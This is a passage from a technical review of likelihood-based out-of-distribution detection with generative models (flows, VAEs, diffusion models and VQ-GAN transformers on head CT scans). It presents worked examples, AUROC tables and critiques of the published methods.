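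Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its LID are high enough. To estimate the LID with a flow, they take the map from Gaussian lists back to images and compute how strongly the image changes as the list changes in each independent direction. The estimate is the number of directions in which the strength of this change is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the estimate matches a simpler one based on neighbouring training images, which requires no OOD data.

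With the same flows as in the table of corrections, the joint test raised the AUROC of a model trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.063 to 0.936 on house numbers (SVHN), and that of a model trained on FashionMNIST from 0.073 to 0.951 on MNIST. The AUROC on faces was still only 0.655. For models trained on SVHN, the joint test gave the same results as plain likelihood. The pattern was similar for diffusion models.

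The identical results come from how Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC. A detector with two thresholds doesn't have a single curve of true and false positives, so they use the best pair of thresholds for each false positive rate. The LID threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect, so the joint test can never score below plain likelihood. A user has to choose one pair of thresholds without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like, so the detector's accuracy in practice will probably be lower. The LID estimates for diffusion models also differ considerably from those of established methods, although detection needs only their ranking.

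### Would a perfect density be enough?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better density models would not solve the problem, because the ranking of images by density depends on the coordinates. Taking the logarithm of brightness is a mild change of coordinates, but an invertible change can reorder densities completely. For example, if x is positive and has density e^−x, the density is 0.61 at x = 0.5 and 0.14 at x = 2. Describing the same data by y = −1/x keeps the points in the same order and loses no information, but the density becomes x²e^−x, which is 0.15 at the first point and 0.54 at the second. With y = 1 − e^−x, every point has density 1, so no density threshold can separate them.

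Changing how an input is represented can change its density without changing whether it is unfamiliar, so low density can't be what makes it unfamiliar. This argument rules out a general guarantee for density-based detection, but it doesn't explain the original failure, which also occurred in PixelCNN, where the choice of coordinates has no effect.

Li and colleagues keep the coordinates fixed and show that the true density can still lose to a wrong one. Familiar values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Under the true density, a value looks less familiar the further it lies from 0 on either side. An unfamiliar value y therefore gets the higher OOD score than a familiar value x if |y| > |x|, which means that y − x and y + x have the same sign. These are independent Gaussians with mean 2 and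 variance 2. Each is positive with a probability of 0.921, so

AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

Now suppose the model puts the mean of the familiar data far too low, at −10 or below. Its density then falls steadily over the whole range of the data, so larger values always look less familiar. The AUROC is the chance that y > x, which is 0.921. No score could do better, because the ratio of the two true densities also rises steadily with the value. Moving the model's mean further towards minus infinity makes its fit to the familiar data arbitrarily bad but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

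The wrong model has this advantage only because its error happens to lower the density on the side where the unfamiliar values fall. If the unfamiliar values had a mean of −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the true density's would still be 0.855. Someone who didn't know which side the unfamiliar values would fall on should prefer the true density.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) make a general version of this reply in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The best possible detector ranks inputs by p_OOD(x)/p(x), where p_OOD is the density of the unfamiliar data. If p_OOD is a constant c everywhere that familiar data can occur, the ratio is c/p(x), so ranking by low density is the best ranking. This extends an argument from Bishop's early work on novelty detection.

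The proof is correct, but its assumption of uniformity is a poor one in pixel space. Images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel arrays are random static, which density models already detect. Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 on noise for both of their models. Images of house numbers look nothing like static. The change-of-coordinates argument applies here too, since a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another.

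Järve and colleagues therefore looked for better coordinates by training a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier and computing likelihoods in that feature space. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.933, while flows and diffusion models on raw pixels had scored about 0.06. The average AUROC was 0.873 on near-OOD sets and 0.917 on far-OOD sets, compared with 0.906 and 0.935 for the best of six established methods. With 200 ImageNet classes as the training set, the averages fell to 0.522 and 0.638, while the best established methods reached 0.837 and 0.939. They suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

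It isn't clear whether a more accurate density would help in feature space. On CIFAR-10 features, the diffusion model was a much better detector than simpler density models such as a single Gaussian, which scored 0.692 on near-OOD sets. On ImageNet-200, the single Gaussian was the better detector. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ImageNet features and deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix, and detection improved at every step. In pixel space, they found no strong link between how well RealNVP flows of various sizes fitted CelebA and how well those flows detected CIFAR-10 images.

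Lily Zhang and colleagues (2021) attribute the high densities that models give unfamiliar images to estimation error rather than to the true density. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang's group assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. The true density of CIFAR-10 photographs at a picture of a house number would then be zero, and any model that gives the picture a high density has made an estimation error. Explanations based on entropy or typicality, which allow a perfect model to fail, would be irrelevant.

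Kamkari and colleagues agree about the lack of overlap, which seems right for house numbers and photographs of animals. They reject poor fit as the explanation because their models assign lower likelihoods to samples the models generate than to unfamiliar images. But that comparison shows only that a distribution can have high density where it has little probability, not that the learned distribution matches the true one.

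The example of the sheet and the thread suggests how both groups can be right. If the true data lie only on the sheet, the thread is an estimation error that ruins detection. Yet removing it would raise the average log-likelihood of the training data by only −log₂ 0.999, or 0.0014 bits per example. The CIFAR-10 Glow uses more than 10,000 bits per image, so maximum-likelihood training provides almost no pressure to correct an error that small.

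## Variational autoencoders and the evidence lower bound

Flows and PixelCNNs compute an image's likelihood exactly, so approximation error can't explain why they assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) computes only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and a loose bound could cause further errors. Researchers can tighten or loosen this bound for a single image without changing the model, which lets them separate errors in the bound from errors in the likelihood. Two of the better detection scores for VAEs also came from adjusting the bound this way.

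### Encoder, decoder and prior

A VAE describes each image x by a list of hidden numbers z, its latent variables. The prior p(z) is the distribution that these numbers come from, usually a standard Gaussian. The decoder is a neural network that turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z), typically with a separate distribution for each pixel. The density of an image is the average of p(x|z) over the prior:

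p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

With 100 latent variables, computing p(x) requires an integral over 100 dimensions. Almost every z drawn from the prior decodes to an image other than x, so estimating the integral from random draws is impractical. The useful values of z are those that could have produced x, and their distribution is the true posterior, p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). The posterior can't be computed directly either, because it contains the unknown p(x). The encoder is a second network that approximates it. The encoder takes x and outputs a Gaussian q(z|x), with a mean and a variance for each latent variable.

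The definition of the posterior gives p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x) for every z. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z|x), gives

log p(x) = log [p(x, z) / q(z|x)] + log [q(z|x) / p(z|x)]

The left side doesn't depend on z, so it stays the same when both sides are averaged over values of z drawn from q:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The average of the first term on the right is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The average of the second is the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. The ELBO can also be written in terms that a computer can evaluate:

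ELBO(x) = average over q of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image from the encoder's output. The second penalizes encoder outputs that lie far from the prior.

Training adjusts both networks to raise the average ELBO of the training images. This also keeps the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood small for those images, but it does not constrain the gap for other kinds of images.

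### An example with one latent variable

Suppose z comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and x comes from a Gaussian with mean z and variance 1. Then x has mean 0 and variance 2, and its log-likelihood at x = 6 is

−½ log(4π) − 6²/4 = −1.27 − 9 = −10.27 nats

The true posterior at any x has mean x/2 and variance ½, so its mean at x = 6 is 3. Suppose the encoder gives the correct posterior for inputs between −2 and 2, but its mean stays at 1 for larger inputs. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. At x = 6 the divergence is 2² / (2 × ½) = 4 nats, so the ELBO is −14.27.

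The encoder's error on an unfamiliar image makes the image look less likely than it is under the model, which helps detection. A large gap between the evidence lower bound and the log-likelihood therefore cannot cause an unfamiliar image to score too high.

### Likelihood regret

In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) use the encoder's mistake as the OOD score. They keep the decoder fixed, search for the Gaussian q that gives the highest ELBO for one particular image, and subtract the ELBO that the trained encoder achieves:

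LR(x) = highest ELBO(x) over all Gaussians q − ELBO(x) with the trained encoder

In the example, the best q at x = 6 has mean 3 and an ELBO of −10.27, so the regret is 4 nats. At x = 2 the encoder is already correct and the regret is zero. The regret is the difference between two ELBOs that contain the same log p(x), which cancels, so it equals the encoder's gap minus the smallest gap that any Gaussian could achieve.

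The score therefore detects inputs on which the encoder works badly, which are not necessarily unlikely inputs. If the encoder in the example had kept following x/2, the regret at x = 6 would be zero, even though that input is more than four standard deviations from the mean.

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways to find the best q. One starts from the trained encoder and adjusts its weights on the single test image for 100 steps. The other keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts the means and variances it produced for that image, for 300 steps. Adjusting the weights worked slightly better in most tests and took less than 0.3 seconds per image.

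They compute an importance-weighted bound before and after the search by drawing K values of z from q(z|x), averaging the ratios p(x, z) / q(z|x), and taking the logarithm of the average. With K = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO, and as K grows it approaches log p(x) for practically any encoder. With unlimited draws, the two bounds would be equal and the regret would be zero, so the score works only because K is small enough for a poor encoder to lower the bound.

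For a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, likelihood regret raised the AUROC on MNIST digits from 0.201 to 0.988. The table gives the AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show results for the same VAE with the compression correction, here using PNG, and with Ren's background-model ratio. LSUN contains photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

| OOD set | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Compression-corrected | Ren's ratio |
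|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| Constant colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.470 |
| Random pixels | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

Likelihood regret is the only score in the table that stays well above 0.5 in every row, though it is weak on faces and scenes. The compression-based score fails badly on random pixels. Noise hardly compresses, so subtracting its file size more than cancels the low likelihood that the VAE gives it. This happens more easily with a VAE than with a Glow because the VAE's likelihoods for different datasets are closer together. House numbers scored 0.49 BPD better than CIFAR-10 under the VAE, compared with 1.40 under the Glow.

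Those VAE figures may be in the wrong unit. The VAE's reported average on random pixels is 5.98 BPD, but no model can average below 8 on independent, uniformly random 8-bit values. If the figures are in nats, the average on noise was 8.6 bits per value and the advantage of house numbers was 0.71 bits, still only half of Glow's.

The search has to be restricted to q. When Xiao and colleagues also let the decoder adapt to the test image, the AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.195, because a decoder can adapt to almost any single image. When only q adapts, the latent variables act as a bottleneck that prevents this. Making the VAE four times as wide lowered the AUROC to 0.790. The researchers attribute this drop to overfitting, which also increases the regret of new images of the familiar kind.

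Likelihood regret did worse than likelihood in a case where likelihood already worked. With house numbers as the training set, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 0.982 to 0.924.

### Changing the prior

The ELBO penalises distance from the prior, so changing the prior changes which images score high. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a single Gaussian prior is the wrong shape for data that fall into separate clusters. A continuous, invertible map can stretch a Gaussian into two dense regions, but it can't separate them completely. Some density always remains between them, and unfamiliar inputs may lie there.

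They first showed this with a small flow trained on two separate clusters of points in a plane. Unfamiliar points halfway between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of familiar points. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the average for the unfamiliar points fell to −40.11.

For images, the researchers trained a VAE on the trousers and sneakers of FashionMNIST. The prior had two peaks, at −75 and +75 in one latent dimension, each with a variance of 1, and the researchers assigned trousers to one peak and sneakers to the other before training. The prior's log-density is about 2,800 nats (75²/2) lower halfway between the peaks than at either peak, so any image encoded there incurs a large penalty. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 with the ordinary prior to 2,822 with the two-peaked prior. Simpler training data can't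 explain the increase, because a VAE with the ordinary prior averaged only 1,977 on the digits when trained on trousers alone and 1,578 when trained on sneakers alone.

However, training does not require the encoder to place unfamiliar images between the peaks, and the method worked less well on more varied data. The effect was smaller with four kinds of clothing. Even one class of CIFAR-10 was too diverse, so Kamoi and Kobayashi used a single cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The two-peaked prior then lowered the likelihood of house-number images under a VAE but had only a limited effect under Glow. They acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to complex datasets, even with prior knowledge of how to group the images.

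### Changing the pixel distribution

The decoder's distribution for each pixel can favour some images regardless of what the model has learned. A Bernoulli decoder, a common choice for greyscale images, outputs a number λ between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel of brightness v, where 0 is black and 1 is white, then contributes

v log₂ λ + (1 − v) log₂(1 − λ)

to the reconstruction term. The best choice is λ = v, which means the decoder has reproduced the pixel perfectly. The contribution is then 0 for a black or white pixel but −1 bit for a mid-grey one. An image of 784 mid-grey pixels therefore scores 784 bits worse than a black-and-white image of the same size, although the decoder has reproduced both without error. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, while pictures of clothes contain a lot of grey.

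*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2021) reports the same kind of bias for the continuous Bernoulli, a version designed for brightness values between 0 and 1. The paper corrects for this bias using the likelihood each image would have if its reconstruction were perfect.

The VAEs of Xiao and colleagues used a categorical distribution instead, with a separate probability for each of the 256 brightness levels. A categorical distribution can give any level a probability close to 1, so it isn't inherently biased toward black and white. The AUROC of likelihood on MNIST was still only 0.201, so the Bernoulli bias can't be the main cause of the failure.

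PixelCNN++ has a related bias, although it computes the likelihood exactly rather than a lower bound. Its distribution for each pixel is a mixture of logistic curves, which are bell-shaped. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) separates the resulting score into how close the predicted value is to the true one and how narrow the curve is. If the curve is centred on the true value, halving its width roughly doubles the probability there. This adds about one bit to the log-likelihood per pixel value, or about 3,072 bits for a 32×32 colour image. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 predicted the pixels of house numbers more accurately than those of CIFAR-10 images, so the house numbers had an advantage even before accounting for width.

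### Hierarchical VAEs

A VAE with a single layer of latent variables models photographs rather poorly. Hierarchical VAEs stack several layers, z₁ to z_L. The top layer z_L comes from a standard Gaussian, each lower layer depends on the one above it, and the decoder produces the image from the lowest layer, z₁.

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) argue that the lowest layer of a hierarchical VAE learns details, such as edges, that are common to most images. They trained one model on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, then compared the two encoders' features for the same images. The features were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones. The model trained on clothes also reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as it reconstructed clothes.

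The sizes of the layers increase this effect. In the greyscale models, the lowest layer had 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 latent variables, while the two highest had 16 and 8. The ELBO adds up a contribution from every latent variable, so even a very unusual value in the top layer has little effect on the total. An image with familiar details can therefore get a high ELBO even if its overall shape is unfamiliar.

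To give the higher layers more influence, Havtorn and colleagues discard what the encoder found in the lowest k layers. They take the layers above k from the encoder as usual and draw the lowest k from the prior, given the layers above. The decoder then has to rebuild the image from its higher-level description, with details that are typical of the training data. For digits, the reconstructions came to look more and more like clothes. The resulting bound is

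L_k(x) = average of [log p(x|z) + log p(z above k) − log q(z above k | x)]

and L₀ is the ordinary ELBO. The OOD score is the difference between the two bounds:

LLR_k(x) = L₀(x) − L_k(x)

The score is the difference between two lower bounds on log p(x), and it is large if the model can describe the image well with low-level latents but not without them. As with likelihood regret, each bound equals log p(x) minus a KL divergence, so log p(x) cancels and the score equals the difference between the two KL divergences.

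For the model trained on FashionMNIST, clothes averaged 0.420 BPD with the ordinary ELBO and 0.476 with L₁. MNIST digits averaged 0.317 with the ELBO and 0.601 with L₁. The ELBO is therefore higher for the digits by about 80 bits per image. The average ratio is 44 bits for clothes and 223 bits for digits, so it correctly ranks the digits as further out of distribution.

The table gives the AUROCs. Inverted Omniglot has its characters in white on black.

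| Training set | OOD set | ELBO | L₁ | L₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.268 | 0.593 | 0.712 | 0.986 (k = 1) |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.916 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.998 (k = 1) |
| FashionMNIST | Inverted Omniglot | 0.261 | 0.450 | 0.557 | 0.954 (k = 1) |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.693 | 0.811 (k = 2) |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.746 | 0.939 (k = 1) |

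BIVA, a more powerful hierarchical VAE with ten layers, reached 0.891 on house numbers with k = 2. Likelihood regret had achieved similar results on the two standard pairs, but it requires a separate search for every image, whereas the ratio needs only a few ordinary passes through the network.

Havtorn and colleagues chose the k with the highest AUROC for each OOD set, but a user can't do this without knowing the unfamiliar images. The choice of k can change which dataset scores higher on average. For the four-layer model trained on CIFAR-10, the average ratio with k = 1 was 14.1 BPD for CIFAR-10 images and only 7.6 for house numbers, which is the wrong order. With k = 2, the averages were 50.6 and 61.4. For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the ratio for every k and flagging an image if any of the values is unusual for familiar images. That rule needs no OOD data,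 but each additional test can add false alarms, and the AUROCs don't measure how well the rule works.

The ratio also assumes that unfamiliar images differ in high-level content. Havtorn and colleagues expect it to fail if the difference is in low-level statistics, as it might be with a faulty sensor. They propose a complementary bound that draws the highest layers from the prior instead, but did not test it.

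### The ELBO of a diffusion model

A diffusion model can be seen as a hierarchical VAE with a fixed encoder. The encoder adds a little Gaussian noise at each of T steps, often 1,000, until nothing of the image remains. If β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, and a_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps, the noisy image is

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The decoder is a network that looks at x_t and predicts ε, and from the prediction it computes a Gaussian for the slightly less noisy image x_{t−1}.

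The ELBO has one KL divergence for each step, which compares the decoder's Gaussian with the true distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t and the original image. That distribution is Gaussian too. With fixed variances, the divergence depends only on the distance between the two means, and this distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Apart from constants and terms for the two ends of the chain,

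−ELBO(x) = Σ w_t × average of ‖ε − predicted ε‖²

If the decoder's variance at step t is β_t, a common choice, the weights are

w_t = β_t / [2 (1 − β_t)(1 − a_t)]

In a widely used schedule, β_t rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The weight is then 0.074 at step 10 and 0.0055 at step 500, so an error at the lower noise level counts about 13 times as much.

The usual training loss for a diffusion model drops the ELBO's weights w_t and weights every step equally. Compared with the ELBO, it gives relatively less weight to low noise levels, which concern fine detail, and more to high noise levels, which concern overall composition. The training loss and the ELBO can therefore rank images differently.

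*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) builds a detector from this division into noise levels. At low noise levels, predicting the noise is easier when the image is simple, even if it is unfamiliar. Their model trained on FashionMNIST had lower errors on MNIST digits than on clothes at low noise levels, but higher errors at high levels. Their score is the average error over the lowest k noise levels minus the average error over all T levels, and a low score marks an image as unfamiliar.

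Suppose a shirt has an average error of 0.30 at low noise levels and a digit has 0.20, but both average 0.15 over all levels, so the overall error can't distinguish them. Subtracting the overall error from the low-noise error gives 0.15 for the shirt and 0.05 for the digit, so the digit is flagged.

Goodier and Campbell use the term ELBO for a quantity that is not strictly a bound on the log-likelihood. They use absolute errors instead of squared ones and weight each step by 0.5 + t/T, which increases with the noise level, whereas the weights in the true ELBO are highest at low noise. The table gives the AUROCs for the full error and for three values of k.

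| Training set | OOD set | All levels | k = T/2 | k = T/3 | k = T/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.947 |

The gain is large on the digits and hardly depends on k. On house numbers, the gain over the full error is at most 0.023.

The AUROC of 0.941 on house numbers for the full error is hard to reconcile with the paper's plot of average errors, in which CIFAR-10 images have higher errors than house numbers at all noise levels. It also conflicts with *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), where a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers the better ELBO. Goodier and Campbell may have counted low errors as the sign of an unfamiliar image. If so, counting high errors as the sign, as is usual, would give AUROCs for the full error of 0.059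 on house numbers and 0.216 on digits, close to the 0.064 and 0.240 that Kamkari and colleagues measured with diffusion likelihoods. The difference between noise levels would then improve detection on house numbers far more than it appears to in the table.

### The bound or the likelihood

A loose bound can wrongly rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones only if it is looser for the familiar ones. The four-layer VAE of Havtorn and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.74 BPD on CIFAR-10 and 2.62 on house numbers. For the true log-likelihoods to be in the right order, the bound would have to be looser on CIFAR-10 images by at least 1.12 BPD, or about 3,440 bits per image. This is very unlikely, since training tightened the bound on CIFAR-10 images and not on house numbers.

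Tightening the bound didn't help either. The AUROC of 0.083 on house numbers came from an importance-weighted bound with 1,000 draws. In a model with thousands of latent variables, even that many draws may leave the bound well below the true log-likelihood, so this result alone doesn't rule out a loose bound as the cause.

Models that compute the likelihood exactly provide stronger evidence. House numbers had an average advantage of 1.12 BPD under the four-layer VAE and 1.11 under BIVA, compared with 1.075 under the Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues and 0.99 under the PixelCNN of Zhang and colleagues. The exact models have no gap between the bound and the likelihood, yet they make almost the same error as models trained on the ELBO, so the likelihood itself must be the main cause.

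Likelihood regret works because the bound is loose, which limits how much it can gain from better VAEs. If an encoder trained on photographs also found the best q for every house number, the regret would be zero for both kinds of image, leaving only the VAE's likelihood to separate them.

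## Vector quantisation and transformers on head scans

A VAE describes an image with continuous latent variables, usually with a fixed Gaussian prior. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE, which instead describes an image with a grid of whole numbers and uses a second network to learn which combinations of these numbers are common. This description is short enough for a transformer to compute the likelihood of an entire 3D scan. On head scans, this likelihood detected every foreign organ, but some changes to the compression gave foreign scans higher likelihoods than normal ones.

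### From voxels to tokens

The encoder is a convolutional network that turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors, roughly one per patch. Vector quantisation then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. The entry's position in the list is the patch's token.

Suppose the codebook has three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances to the entries are 0.73, 0.13 and 3.53. The second entry is closest, so the token is 2. The decoder receives (1, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.3) and rebuilds the image from the full grid of these entries.

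Choosing the nearest entry blocks ordinary training, because a tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the token unchanged, and the gradient is then zero. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, skips the quantisation step and copies the decoder's gradient to the encoder. The codebook learns nothing this way, so the loss has two more terms. For a feature vector z and its nearest entry e, Lai, Zou and Lerman (2022), in *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder*, give it as

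loss = ‖image − reconstruction‖² + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β ‖z − sg(e)‖²

where sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The second term pulls the codebook entry towards the feature vectors assigned to it, and the third keeps the encoder's output close to the entry.

Training with squared error makes reconstructions blurry when each token covers a large patch. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) addressed this with the VQ-GAN, which adds a perceptual loss and a discriminator. The perceptual loss compares the image and its reconstruction through the features of a pretrained network. The discriminator is a network that learns to tell reconstructions from real images. Both help keep the reconstructions convincing at higher compression.

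### Why the first stage cannot tell rare from common

The encoder of a VQ-VAE is deterministic, so it gives one codebook entry a probability of 1 and the others 0. During training, the prior gives every entry the same probability, 1/K. The KL divergence between the two is

1 × log(1 ÷ 1/K) = log K

whichever entry the encoder chose. *SoftVQ-VAE* (2024) sets this beside the Gaussian case, where the divergence depends on the mean and variance that the encoder outputs. By contrast, a VQ-VAE with 1,573 tokens and a codebook of 256 charges the same 8,723 nats for a head, a liver or a blank volume.

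That leaves only the reconstruction error to separate images, and it does so poorly. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, measured it for a VQ-GAN trained on head CTs. The errors for familiar and unfamiliar scans overlapped substantially, and some unfamiliar kinds had much lower errors than head scans did. Dividing each error by the scan's average brightness improved detection of other organs, but not of damaged head scans.

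*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs* (2025) examines whether the uniform prior is best, and finds that the average divergence is lowest when the prior is the encoder's average output over the data. Computing this prior amounts to counting how often each token occurs. A token that covers half of all patches would then add 0.7 nats to the divergence each time it occurs, and one that occurs once in 10,000 patches would add 9.2.

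The second stage freezes the trained VQ-VAE, uses it to encode the training images as grids of tokens, lays out each grid as a sequence s, and trains an autoregressive network on these sequences. The network predicts each token's probability from the tokens before it, as PixelCNN does with pixels, and log p(s) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

With this network as the prior, the KL term of the evidence lower bound becomes −log p(s). The token log-likelihood is therefore the bound without its reconstruction term. It measures how likely a scan's tokens are under the prior, but does not measure how well they reconstruct the scan.

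### Segmentation uncertainty on damaged scans

Graham and colleagues wanted to filter the scans given to a network that outlines bleeding on head CTs. A scan counts as familiar here if it resembles the network's training data, so all 687 of their training scans show a bleed. The scans came from several British sites in a clinical trial, and 221 of them had hand-drawn outlines.

Before building the filter, they tested whether the segmentation network needed one. They compared softmax confidence, an ensemble of five networks trained on different subsets of the data, and Monte Carlo dropout with five passes. For each method, they averaged the confidence over the voxels (3D pixels) in each connected lesion. All three failed on scans of other organs. The table gives the AUROC for separating true from false lesions on head scans with various kinds of damage. "Background" means the empty space around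 the head has a value other than 0, and "dimmed" means all intensities are at 10% or 1% of their proper values.

| Damage | Softmax | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Noise | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Background | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Flipped | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Slices missing | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Skull removed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Dimmed | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

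Softmax's higher AUROC than the ensemble on undamaged scans is misleading. The softmax network outlined many false lesions with low confidence, and these easy cases raised its score. AUROC does not reward a network for avoiding such mistakes. All three methods fail on scans with the wrong background, no skull, or dimmed intensities.

### Token likelihoods on head scans

The filter starts with a VQ-GAN that halves each side of the scan four times. This reduces a grid of 176 × 208 × 176 voxels to 11 × 13 × 11 = 1,573 tokens from a codebook of 256. Each token stands for 4,096 voxels and takes 8 bits, so an encoded scan takes up about 1.5 kilobytes.

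The scans need to be compressed because a transformer's attention compares every element of a sequence with every other. The 1,573 tokens require about 2.5 million comparisons, while the 6.4 million voxels would require more than 41 trillion. Even for the tokens, Graham and colleagues used a 22-layer Performer, a transformer that approximates attention to save memory.

They then computed log p(s) for 47 head scans from another source, for damaged copies of these scans, and for scans of other organs. The table gives some of the averages. The per-token figure is the negative log-likelihood divided by 1,573, in nats if the logarithms are natural, as they normally are in deep-learning software.

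| Scans | Log-likelihood | Cost per token | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal head CT | −5,803 | 3.7 | – |
| Mild noise (σ = 0.1) | −5,793 | 3.7 | 0.49 |
| Flipped left to right | −5,850 | 3.7 | 0.55 |
| Top slices missing | −6,382 | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| Strong noise (σ = 0.2) | −6,637 | 4.2 | 0.98 |
| Skull removed | −7,226 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| Head MRI | −7,288 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus MRI | −7,465 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
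| Upside down | −9,036 | 5.7 | 1.00 |
| Liver CT | −11,116 | 7.1 | 1.00 |

All ten collections of other scans had an AUROC of 1.00, so every foreign scan was less likely than every normal head.

Guessing uniformly among 256 entries would cost 5.5 nats per token. On normal heads the transformer needs 3.7, which is the cost of choosing among 40 equally likely entries, so it has learned a good deal about how heads are arranged. On liver scans it needs 7.1, which corresponds to an average probability of about 1 in 1,170. If the transformer were merely ignorant about livers, it could spread its probability evenly and pay 5.5 nats. To pay more, it must put most of its probability on tokens that don't occur. It expects parts of a head and finds something else, and this makes the liver easy to detect. (In base 2, uniform guessing would cost 8, so this reading depends on the logarithms being natural.)

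The transformer predicts the tokens of the head MRIs, the hippocampus MRIs and the heads without skulls better than uniform guessing would, even though it trained on nothing of the kind. This is probably because much of each volume is empty. It detects these scans only because it predicts normal heads better still, by a margin of 1,400 to 1,700 nats per scan, compared with 5,300 for livers.

Scans with low likelihood also tended to be segmented poorly. Most of the scans with many false lesions had a log-likelihood below −7,000, which Graham and colleagues suggest as a cut-off. They chose this value using the same scans it is meant to filter, so a new hospital would have to check it. Most head scans with strong noise or missing top slices would pass, since both groups average above −7,000.

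Graham and colleagues see little harm in the failures on mild noise and left-right flips, because the segmentation network handles both well and a head is nearly symmetrical. They recommend using the likelihood to reject very unusual scans and the network's confidence for the rest. This is sensible for noise. A mirrored scan is more worrying, because the network may outline the bleed perfectly but on the wrong side of the brain, and neither check would detect the error.

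The training scans with the lowest likelihoods were badly aligned, were missing the top of the brain or showed patient movement. In the 2023 version of the study, Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates a few bad scans in its training data. Lai and colleagues found less tolerance in a VQ-VAE trained on photographs of faces. Only 5% of the training faces wore masks, but most of the ten faces they generated did. The masked faces formed a consistent group, which may be easier to learn than scattered faults. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection from Anomalous Training Data via Iterative Latent Token Masking* addresses contaminated training data by using a transformer's token probabilities to find and mask anomalous tokens.

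### Finding the lesion instead of the unsuitable scan

Medical researchers had earlier used token likelihoods to detect disease. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, exclude disease detection from their survey because it is a separate clinical task, whereas OOD detection protects another model from unsuitable inputs. The filter of Graham and colleagues treats a bleed as normal, but a disease detector would need to flag it. The two tasks also need different scores, since a lesion may cover only a few tokens.

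Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Latent Space Restoration Using Vector Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, trained one VQ-VAE on slices of normal brain MRIs and another on slices of normal abdominal CTs. They found that a VQ-VAE with enough tokens reconstructs abnormal regions too, which makes its training loss a poor anomaly score. But the tokens for those regions are unusual, so an autoregressive network gives them low probabilities. Their score for a slice is the sum of its tokens' negative log-probabilities, counting only those above 7 nats.

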